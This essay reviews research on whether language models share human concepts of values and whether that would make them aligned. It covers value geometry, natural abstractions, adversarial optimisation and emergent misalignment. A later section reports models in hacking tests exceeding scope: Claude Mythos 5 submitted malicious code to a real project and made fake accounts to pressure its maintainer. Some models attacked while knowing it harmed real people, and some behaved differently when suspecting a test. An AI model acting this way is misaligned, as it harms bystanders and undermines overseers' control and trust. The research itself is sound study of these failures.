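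The directions also depend heavily on the example sentences. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions for the largest dense model from 30 moral scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. The old and new directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations, computed by the same method from the original sentences, had a cosine of about 0.41. Some of the mismatch is noise, because there were only five new scenarios per foundation. But if the direction for "care" changes this much with the texts used, fine distinctions among the foundations can't mean much.

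Moral distinctions that probes can read easily may also play only a small part in how a model arranges moral sentences overall. The probes identified each foundation almost perfectly, but when Reblitz-Richardson grouped moral sentences by their internal vectors, without labels, the clusters barely matched the foundations (0.03, where 1 is a perfect match). In small models, linear probes could likewise separate warm from cool colour names, although overall agreement with perception was weak.

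### Fairness beside authority

Yu and colleagues looked for the two groups in the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a vector for each of five foundations from about 200 short scenarios, then measured how well the vectors separated Reddit posts people had labelled with different foundations.

According to the paper's abstract, models distinguish the moral foundations in a way that aligns with human judgments. Every base model separated posts about each foundation from non-moral posts, but often weakly. In the best base model, a moral post scored higher than a non-moral one about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

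The arrangement of the foundations only partly matched the theory. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. Sanctity was far from all the other foundations in 12 models, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority. Loyalty and authority were close together in every model, as the theory predicts, and were also the most similar pair in Reblitz-Richardson's printed values.

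Abootorabi's team did find the two groups, with CAA vectors about 0.10 more similar within groups than between them. But its version of the theory uses Atari's split of fairness into equality and proportionality, and puts equality with care, and proportionality with loyalty, authority and sanctity. This might partly explain why fairness was near authority in Yu's models, since scenarios about fairness often involve cheating, which is closer to proportionality than to equality. The evidence is again thin, because there are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into a pair and a group of four, so the theory's division would fit best by chance one time in 15.

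Models could also depart from the theory and still match people. Yu and colleagues note that fairness doesn't consistently go with care in some non-Western samples either. They also suggest that training that rewards compliance may have drawn fairness, loyalty and authority together in models. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need people's judgments about the same scenarios.

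### What people and models associate with abstract words

People seem to understand abstract words such as "justice" and "loyalty" partly through feelings and experiences. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested whether 21 models draw on the same kinds of associations. They repeated, with the models, an experiment in which people listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. A language model then sorted the answers into four categories, illustrated here with answers for "sympathy": sensory or motor ("hug"), social ("friends"), internal state ("joy") and verbal association ("sun").

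| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (reliability ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The correlations show whether models and people used each category for the same words. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest correlation, 0.38, and larger models did no better overall. The models agreed with each other much more than with people.

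The people in this experiment responded to German words, while the models received English translations, which could have lowered agreement. But a second experiment with English words and different categories gave almost the same result, with a best score of 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92. Chlapanis and colleagues consider the gap specific to abstract concepts. But the best model reached only 0.53 on concrete words, against the same ceiling, so models seem to differ from people on property listing in general.

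Models did far better when asked direct questions. In a third experiment, they rated how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 things, including colour, emotion and morality. The best average correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, against a ceiling of 0.87. On the four scales for emotion, positive or negative feeling, morality and thought, every model's average correlation was between 0.59 and 0.79. This fits the high agreement that earlier studies found on how pleasant words are.

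The contrast is even larger for geometry. Chlapanis and colleagues used RSA to compare the distances between words in the model and human data. The average score over the 21 models was 0.68 for the ratings but only 0.08 for the listed properties. On 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the scores were 0.49 and 0.10. How a model arranges abstract concepts therefore depends greatly on the task. Part of the difference may arise because the human data combine the experiences of many people, while one model asked ten times may keep giving the same few ideas.

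The models' focus on verbal associations was hard to change. Asking for 12 properties instead of four raised Claude Opus 4.6's correlation with people from 0.27 to 0.35 but had little effect on the other two leading models. Telling models to recall personal experiences of the word lowered the correlation, from 0.30 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4. Models without instruction tuning matched people moderately better, but they needed worked examples to do the task, which may have influenced their answers.

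### Values compared with colours

A correlation of 0.51 with the circle of values is well below the 0.77 between GPT-4's and people's ratings of 93 colours. It is above the best score of 0.24 for 18 colour words in the 2021 study, but that study used Kendall's tau, which usually gives lower numbers than Spearman's correlation. The 2021 study also used models' representations unmodified, so the closest equivalent for values is the 0.22 for raw activations. These similar scores suggest that colours and values may be about equally hard to recover from ordinary text.

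This comparison can only be rough, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between values. CIELAB is imperfect, but it is based on measurements of colour perception, and Kawakita's group could check it against new ratings. None of these studies compares the even circle of values with people's judgments of how similar values are. If the circle correlated with those judgments at only 0.6, a model that matched people perfectly would also score 0.6, and 0.51 would be close to the best possible result.

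People also disagree more about values than about colours. Participants with typical colour vision arrange colours in much the same circle, so their average describes nearly all of them. But if some participants think fairness means equal shares and others think it means earned rewards, their average may not describe anyone. Researchers would need a human reliability ceiling for each group they compare, and the studies of value geometry don't report any.

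There is little evidence on whether a model's arrangement of values varies with language or culture. Yu's models came from American, French and Chinese developers, and fairness sat near authority in models from all three countries. The only exceptions were the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model, but the other six Qwen models showed the usual pattern. A developer's country is also a poor guide to culture, because all these models learned from large amounts of English text. Abootorabi and colleagues name other languages and cultures as an open question.

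The experiment on Russian and English colour names suggests a way to study this question. Researchers could ask people in several countries to judge directly how similar pairs of values are, and ask models the same questions in each country's language. They would then compare each model's answers in Japanese, for example, with those of Japanese and American participants. If a model's answers matched the Americans' answers better in every language, the model would have learned one group's arrangement of values and translated it.

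## Do human-like concepts make human values easier to learn?

Even a model that arranged values exactly as people do would have to learn what a particular person approves of. That person can rate only a few cases, so the model must generalize from those ratings to unrated cases. Several researchers argue that a model will generalize as people would only if it and people treat the same cases as similar.

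### From one rating to three actions

Suppose a person rates one action, refusing to pay a taxi driver, at −1 on a scale from −1 (wrong) to 1 (right). Two learners must guess the ratings for stealing a coin from a shop and paying for a coffee. One has human-like similarities. The other goes by wording, so it treats refusing to pay as much like paying. With the actions in the order taxi, coin, coffee, their invented similarity matrices are

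$$K_{\text{human-like}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.2\\0.8&1&0.1\\0.2&0.1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad K_{\text{wording}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2&0.8\\0.2&1&0.1\\0.8&0.1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Gaussian process regression, a standard method for predicting from similarities, guesses an unrated action's score as

$$\hat y=k^\top K_r^{-1}y$$

where *y* holds the known ratings, *K*ᵣ the similarities among the rated actions, and *k* their similarities to the new one. With a single rating, the guess is that rating multiplied by the similarity.

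| | Human-like learner | Wording learner |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a coin, after one rating | −0.80 | −0.20 |
| Paying for a coffee, after one rating | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Stealing a coin, after coffee is also rated 1 | −0.88 | −0.50 |

After one rating, the wording learner ranks stealing the coin above buying the coffee. The second rating corrects this, so the learner can still learn the person's values despite the wrong similarities, but it learns them more slowly and may do something harmful in the meantime.

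### When partial agreement is worst

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out how many examples a learner needs when its similarities only partly match its teacher's. Their teacher describes a new object through comparisons, such as "it is closer to the dog than to the car". The student applies each comparison to its own arrangement, where a share *ε* of them are reversed. Mathematically, this is like sending a message down a line that flips a share *ε* of its bits. Each comparison carries

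$$C=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information, so the student needs at least 1/*C* times as many comparisons as one who agrees with the teacher completely.

| Comparisons reversed | Comparisons needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 5.3 |
| 40% | 34 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 90% | 1.9 |

A student can learn nothing from the comparisons when 50 per cent of them are reversed, but they become useful again at 90 per cent, because a student who knows that most are reversed can flip them back. Performance plotted against agreement should therefore form a U, with the worst learners at intermediate levels of agreement.

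Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments by 1,200 people. They measured how well each model learned new classes of picture from between 1 and 80 examples per class. The five models that agreed most with people learned best. The five least human-like models came next, and the five closest to the average level of agreement did worst. The same order appeared when they tested models on unusual pictures:

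| Correct answers | Most human-like five | Middle five | Least human-like five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the theory probably doesn't explain why the least human-like models did well. In the theory, models learn worst when they agree with people at chance level, whereas the "middle" models in the results were those nearest the average. Trained models are unlikely to contradict people most of the time. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the least human-like standard model still matched 36 per cent of people's broad odd-one-out choices, just above chance. Such a model is near the bottom of the theoretical curve, so it should learn worst of all.

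Differences between families of models could produce the U shape instead. All the BEiT models had very low agreement with people and learned well from few examples. Almost all the MobileNets, small models designed for phones, had low to medium agreement and learned poorly. Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjusted their correlations for accuracy on ordinary photographs, but that adjustment wouldn't remove every difference between such families.

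A partly human-like arrangement of concepts could also be harmful in itself. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes earlier work in which simple adjustments towards human similarity judgments made image models worse at other tasks, but an adjustment that preserved the arrangement of close neighbours did not make them worse. A model could therefore lose useful fine distinctions before it gains the broad human ones.

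Changing one model's agreement with people is a better test than comparing different models. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* trained image models on human-like similarities, and accuracy with one example per class rose in 32 of 40 cases. The trained models' agreement with people ended up close to the human reliability ceiling, so the result supports a benefit from high agreement but provides little evidence about intermediate agreement.

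### Fifty actions and a moral score

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths applied the idea to moral judgments. They wrote 50 short actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. American volunteers rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100, and the similarity of the two actions in each of the 1,225 pairs.

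Each learner was given a bandit task, which involves repeatedly picking one of several options and learning only that option's reward. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from ten actions and received a reward close to the chosen action's average moral rating. It learned on 25 of the actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Actions rated below 50 counted as bad. The learners were simple statistical methods that used a fixed similarity matrix, much like those in the taxi example.

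In a preliminary simulation with invented moral scores, Wynn's group computed a similarity matrix from the scores, then degraded it by replacing the scores of up to 50 actions with random ones. Over 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner, the more closely the degraded matrix agreed with the true one, the fewer immoral choices the learners made (correlations of −0.70 to −0.80) and the less time they needed to learn (−0.61 to −0.74). Below a certain level of agreement, they did worse than a learner that ignored similarity. These results were almost inevitable, because two actions are similar in the true matrix exactly when their moral scores are close, so the matrix already contains the information the learners need.

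The results here showed no U-shaped curve, as Wynn's theory predicts. The learner in that theory assumes its own similarities are correct, whereas the student in the earlier theory knows how often the comparisons are reversed and can correct for it. Real learners usually lack that knowledge, so very low agreement should be worse for them than partial agreement.

The main experiment avoided the circularity by using people's similarity ratings, which they gave separately from their moral ratings. Wynn and colleagues gave the learner a similarity matrix from each of 20 language models. The matrices' correlations with the human matrix ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. On new actions, learners with more human-like matrices earned more reward (a correlation of 0.63) and made fewer bad choices (−0.69). Similarities between rated and unrated actions mattered more than those among rated actions, as expected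 if the learner was generalizing ratings from old actions to new ones.

During learning, however, learners with more human-like matrices made slightly more bad choices (correlation 0.14). Wynn's group explains that these learners chose more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer severely bad ones. The paper's very small p-values also overstate the evidence. It reports a correlation of 0.13 as highly significant, which is possible only if the calculation treats repeated runs with the same 20 matrices as independent.

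A control experiment compared people's similarity ratings with a matrix based on the length of each action's description:

| Similarity used | Bad choices in 1,000, while learning | Bad choices in 1,000, new actions | Average moral rating, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 38 | 18 | 71 |
| Length of description | 594 | 438 | 52 |

The gap is very large, but description length is a very weak baseline. With 25 actions and 1,000 choices, a learner could have just remembered the rating of each action it tried. The 594 bad choices therefore mainly show how much an irrelevant similarity measure can hurt. Performance also improved when Wynn's group gradually moved language models' similarity matrices towards the human one, which is more informative because only the similarities changed.

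The results were broadly similar for eight other qualities, including honesty, fairness and loyalty. The exception was difficulty, for which learners with more human-like matrices did somewhat worse on new actions. No single matrix can suit every judgment, because two actions can be alike in fairness but very different in difficulty. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites long-standing evidence that people's similarity judgments change with context.

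The experiment shows that human-like similarities can help a learner predict approval from limited feedback. It used 50 actions adapted from one collection and used averages over about 20 people to represent human values. The learner's only aim was to earn high ratings, so the experiment didn't test whether a system with other aims would act on what it had learned.

Wynn and colleagues also gave nine chat models the task in words. The models made almost no bad choices (even the worst model averaged fewer than three), which left little room for human-like similarities to help. The correlation between a model's reward and its agreement with people's similarity ratings was only 0.10.

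### Asking people what is similar

Similarity judgments can also help a machine learn individual preferences. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, showed ten people three movements of a simulated robot arm at a time and asked which two were most alike. They trained a representation on 100 answers from each person, then used it to learn each person's preferences, such as keeping the arm near the table or away from a laptop. It predicted preferences better than a randomly initialised network, even for a person whose similarity judgments it had not been trained on.

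In simulations by Bobu's group, representations trained directly on preferences often did worse than random ones. The group suggests that these representations had picked up features that happened to correlate with the preferred movements. In Wynn's simulation, a misleading similarity matrix also did worse than no matrix. Most of the ten human participants had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters had told them which two features mattered, so their judgments may have been less noisy than usual.

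### Must concepts come before values?

In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that aligning concepts between people and AI systems is necessary, not just helpful, before they can even attempt to align values. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) makes much the same argument.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) makes the formal case using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers what they want. Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant but can reach the bakery only by walking through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

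The remedy is to infer her rewards *R* and her understanding of the situation, *T̃*, together from her path *ζ*:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

Rane's group tested this on small mazes, with four simulated people who differed in which goal they preferred and whether they knew about the shortcuts. An algorithm that inferred only rewards failed when the person preferred a goal but didn't know how to reach it. The joint algorithm got that case right, as did 70 of 100 human participants. Its judgments correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the reward-only algorithm, but each correlation is based on only four cases, and the difference comes mostly from one of them.

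The argument shows that an observer who doesn't know how a person understands a situation can badly misread that person's values, but not that the observer must understand the situation in the same way. The successful algorithm represented the shortcut and also allowed for the possibility that the person didn't know about it. An AI system with a very different concept geometry could in principle do the same if it had an accurate model of human concepts.

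### Training large language models

The representation a language model starts with can affect what it learns from later training. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trained copies of a small model on separate facts and tested whether each copy could combine them. Giving the weakest copy the internal representation of a stronger one raised its accuracy from 22 to 40 per cent. The facts were about invented people and cities, so the experiment does not show whether the same is true of learning values.

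Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, came closer to testing the mechanism on values. They trained four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time, for 49 values taken from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They then measured how each model's choices changed on 66 values. If a model sided with a value at rate *a* before training and *a*′ after it, and the rate rose, the spread was

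$$G=\frac{a'-a}{1-a}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that occurred. The best measures of similarity between values inside the untrained model predicted this spread with a correlation of 0.45. Similarity between written descriptions of the values, measured with a separate text encoder, managed only 0.05.

The effects of training on one value therefore tend to spread to others that the model represents as similar, though much of the spread remains unexplained. The study didn't measure whether those similarities were human-like, but grouping values by the model's own similarities captured the spread better than a grouping based partly on Schwartz's theory. If a model's similarities differ from people's, training could change values that its developers didn't expect to affect. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them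 more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, changed models' internal similarities directly. They used 251,334 human judgments of everyday actions to train four models in two ways. One method taught the models to prefer the answers people gave. The other adjusted the models' internal similarities to match similarities among the human judgments, without training them on the answers. The adjusted models became better at refusing disguised harmful requests, while the models trained on answers became worse.

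That is promising evidence that a more human-like moral geometry makes good behaviour carry over to unfamiliar cases. Part of the improvement may be general caution, because the three adjusted Qwen models also refused more harmless requests, although the fourth model, from OpenAI, became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Training on shuffled judgments also produced some of the benefit. The method inferred human similarity from similar moral ratings within the same category, without asking people which actions were alike, so it taught the models the ratings in another form, as Wynn's simulation did.

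A language model can evidently learn to state people's moral judgments without grouping actions by similarity as people do, which is a problem for the claim that concepts must come first. The models trained on answers learned to give the human moral judgment for new actions 69 to 78 per cent of the time, while the match between their internal similarities and the human ones, averaged over layers, stayed at about 0.05. The adjusted models raised that match to between 0.24 and 0.28 but improved only slightly, if at all, at giving the judgments.

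## Would shared value concepts be enough for alignment?

Language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about what people want, admire and regret before anyone trains them to behave well. If this gives a model a usable concept of human values, developers may only need to direct later training at that concept instead of teaching it from scratch. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described this hope in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*.

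### The hopeful argument

Wentworth starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world itself favours certain concepts, so that a wide range of learners will find them. An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest. The exact positions of a tree's molecules tell an observer on the next hill nothing useful, because the motion of the air in between drowns out their effects. The fact that the tree is an oak does tell the observer something, for example about other oaks. A learner that has to predict the world with limited memory should therefore end up with a concept of trees. From there, the argument runs as follows:

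1. The world contains natural abstractions, summaries that remain useful for predicting almost anything at a distance.
2. Many kinds of learner, including neural networks trained to predict, come to use these summaries and store them in a simple form, such as one direction in a model's internal state.
3. Human values, or something close enough to serve as a target, are among them.
4. When developers train the model on feedback about what people want, it uses the concept it already has, because that is the easiest way to score well.
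5. The resulting system is trustworthy enough to help align its successors.

Wentworth put the chance of getting through the first three steps at about 70 per cent, and the chance of the fourth, given the first three, at 10 to 20 per cent. Together these give 7 to 14 per cent, which fits his estimate of about 10 per cent that the whole path would work in the short term. His long-term estimate was roughly half that. He later narrowed the third step. He thought it at least 85 per cent likely that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less sure about human values themselves.

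### When is an abstraction natural?

Later work by Wentworth makes the idea precise. Let *X*₁ to *Xₙ* be separate parts of a system and Λ a summary of it. The summary is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Lambda=f_i(X_i)\ \text{for every } i$$

The first condition, mediation, means the summary accounts for everything the parts have in common. The second, redundancy, means anyone can work out the summary from any single part.

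Suppose someone picks at random between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, then shows each of several observers a different batch of 100 flips of the chosen coin. The coin's bias is a natural latent. An observer who knows the bias learns nothing more about the other batches from their own (mediation), and any one batch is enough to identify the bias almost with certainty (redundancy), since the fair coin gives about 50 heads and the other about 90. If each observer sees only one flip, mediation still holds but redundancy fails, because the best guess from one flip is right only 70 per cent of the time.

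There is a theorem that summaries meeting both conditions can be translated between two agents, even if the agents model the same data differently. The theorem doesn't establish which things in the world meet the conditions. For "fairness" to meet them, a learner would have to get roughly the same concept from court judgments alone as from family stories alone. Reblitz-Richardson's probes are a small test of this kind, and the result is discouraging because the direction for "care" depended heavily on which moral scenarios it came from.

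The evidence for the first two steps is much better for objects than for values. Some image networks have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees, and language models sort everyday things into broadly human categories, but text and image models agree far less on finer distinctions. For values, the best match to Schwartz's circle was only moderate.

### Do human values belong on the list?

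Human values come from one species' evolution and history, and intelligent social insects would presumably value other things. Wentworth argues that human values can still be a good abstraction, just as "tree" is. Trees are also products of evolutionary accidents, but the concept captures what we can learn about other trees by studying one. He treats values as a property of humans, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees.

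This reply works better for what people share than for what they disagree about. If relations among moral concerns vary between societies, as they did in Atari's surveys, then one society's conduct won't reveal another's values, and information about values isn't redundant across societies. Wentworth himself has said that arguments from cultural differences are the main kind that make him doubt that human values are a natural abstraction.

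A second reply drops the claim that the world favours human values. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could acquire a human concept of goodness even if no alien would find it. For current models, that is enough for step 3. But the concept then depends on the training data, and developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check and on text that other models wrote.

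Critics of convergence argued in 2026 that even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people built and aimed, so adding them to the training data would not remove the human selection in photographs and captions. They also pointed to physics, where a concept can work well in one range of conditions and change its meaning outside it. In Newton's physics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, but in Einstein's, a helium nucleus has slightly less mass than its protons and neutrons do separately. The two concepts of mass give nearly the same numbers for everyday objects, so no amount of everyday data would distinguish them.

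Human selection is a minor problem when the aim is to learn human values, but the example of mass is more troubling. A model's concept of harm could match the human one in every situation that people have written about, yet differ in situations that only powerful AI systems would create.

Some also dispute whether actual human values are the right target. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point to humanity's moral record as evidence that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They discuss arguments that people have reason to distrust some of their values because of how natural selection shaped them. A model that had learned exactly what people value would have learned those suspect values too.

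### Agreement that breaks under pressure

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, a rival view from May 2026, accepts that different learners often arrive at the same concepts, but suggests that this may be because they have similar data, goals and designs. Sharks and dolphins, similarly, had very different ancestors but have similar bodies because both had to swim fast. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look nothing like either. Agreement between learners could likewise disappear if their data, goals or designs changed.

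Image classifiers can agree with people on ordinary photographs but disagree on slightly altered ones. A good classifier labels ordinary photographs of apples correctly, but adding faint noise designed to raise its score for "toaster" can make it classify an apple as a toaster with high confidence, even though people see hardly any change.

A little arithmetic shows why ordinary tests miss this. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high consists of *n* = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a simple classifier's toaster score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by *δ* = 1/255, the smallest step in most image files, moves the score by about

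$$0.01\,\delta\sqrt{n}\approx 0.015\ \text{ if the changes are random,}\qquad 0.01\,\delta\,n\approx 5.9\ \text{ if each change follows the sign of its weight.}$$

The designed noise has 388 times the effect of random noise of the same size. Real classifiers are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them in much the same way. In tests on ordinary photographs, as with random noise, a classifier's many small departures from the human concept mostly cancel out, whereas optimisation makes them all add up.

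The same could happen to a learned concept of goodness. A system that uses the concept to judge everyday requests might almost always agree with people, but one that searches millions of plans for the highest goodness score is likely to find a plan that scores well and that people would not consider good. Reinforcement learning does a similar search during training, since it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

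Some people think that Claude Opus 3, a 2024 model from Anthropic, acquired a general concept of the good. If that concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, it should hold up under further optimisation, and it might be reasonable to let such a model help design its successors. If the concept is only convergent, the model could be genuinely good in ordinary use and still become unreliable once that concept is being maximised. The model would behave the same way in ordinary conversations in either case, so good behaviour there isn't evidence for one view over the other.

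Better design may narrow the gap. In 2024, Stanislav Fort's team built classifiers that processed each picture at several resolutions and had to answer consistently. Changes that fooled these classifiers tended to make sense to people. For example, the attack turned a cloud into a mountain by drawing a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. Other researchers later defeated much of this defence with attacks tailored to it. The design therefore brought the classifiers' concepts closer to human ones but did not make those concepts safe to optimise.

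Developers can also have a system consider only plans that people would ordinarily think of and use its concept of goodness to reject the bad ones, instead of searching for the plan with the highest score. People's own concept of goodness may not clearly apply to extreme cases, so some of the divergence there might not be a mistake by the model. But a system limited to ordinary plans would lose some of the benefits that make powerful AI attractive.

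### Knowing that an attack would do harm

Even an accurate concept of harm doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid harm. The clearest recent evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute's summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), reports that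 nobody came to harm.

In its reasoning, the model described the people it was attacking as simulated characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model would stop if it had better information. They took the transcript from just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of the model's earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

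After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, although the facts it had should have made an explicit instruction unnecessary. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between answers and actions when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

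A larger test used 100 simulated hacking tasks and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
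| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it expected the attempt to fail, so its score may not reflect better values. The low rates of Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because these models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra described the results it received as fabricated in 89 per cent of its runs, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

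One explanation for the gap is that the models represent an attack as harmful but carry it out anyway. Another is that they don't apply their concept of harm while working on a hard task. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with attacks contained any reasoning about harm to real people. Running a linear probe for harm on a model's internal state during an attack could help distinguish the two explanations. If the probe detected a representation of the harm, the concept was present but had too little influence on the model's behaviour.

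Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task shaped its conclusions. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. That is suggestive, but the maintainer was real, so a model could more easily argue for the correct conclusion without using invalid arguments. Repeating the test with a simulated maintainer would show whether the models' mistakes always favour attacking.

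Anthropic found similar problems in separate incidents, where Claude models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and took harmful actions to complete a task. So the gap between knowing and acting is not limited to one test.

This also limits what studies of concept geometry can reveal. Researchers usually use direct questions or short texts, which resemble the conditions in which Mythos 5 gave the right answer. A model could match the human arrangement of harm, honesty and consent in every such study and still fail to consider them 50 steps into a difficult task.

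### Narrow training, broad change

Wentworth's fourth step requires that feedback on a limited set of cases engage a general concept. The best evidence that this can happen is a result called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley's group reported in 2025 that when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries very little information about what a villain is like, so the researchers suggest that training may have drawn on a representation already in the model.

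They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal state using a few features from a very large set. One of the 2.1 million features, which they called a "toxic persona", was more active in the misaligned models. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Further training on 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

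Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 17 to 35 per cent of a separate set of open-ended questions. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature, without that training, raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62 per cent. Steering also lowered the rate to about 1 per cent in some misaligned models. Only about a fifth of the features they selected could cause misalignment, but random features almost never did.

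A search of a million web documents for text that activated the effective features found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that a model's concept of bad conduct comes from human writing. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the training text evidently matters as well as its subject.

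*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of the opposite effect. The researchers started with a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to be helpful but not safe. They trained copies on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary requests and half safe responses to a single kind of request, involving either harassment or illegal acts. The copies became safer across many other categories, including some that the researchers had carefully removed from the training examples. Much of this could come from learning to refuse, which is simpler than learning to be good. But the safe responses followed different ethical theories, and the models also took on beliefs that matched the theory they were trained on. For example, a model trained on consequentialist responses agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements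 about strict moral duties.

### One concept of bad conduct, or several?

These results suggest that models have something like a general scale from good to bad conduct and that training can move them along it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before training each model on harmful examples, they measured how close its internal representations of 822 prompts were to those of the examples. Prompts closer to the examples tended to get more malicious answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. That figure uses the best layer and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts would be weaker. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal states before training could predict how misaligned its answers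 would be afterwards.

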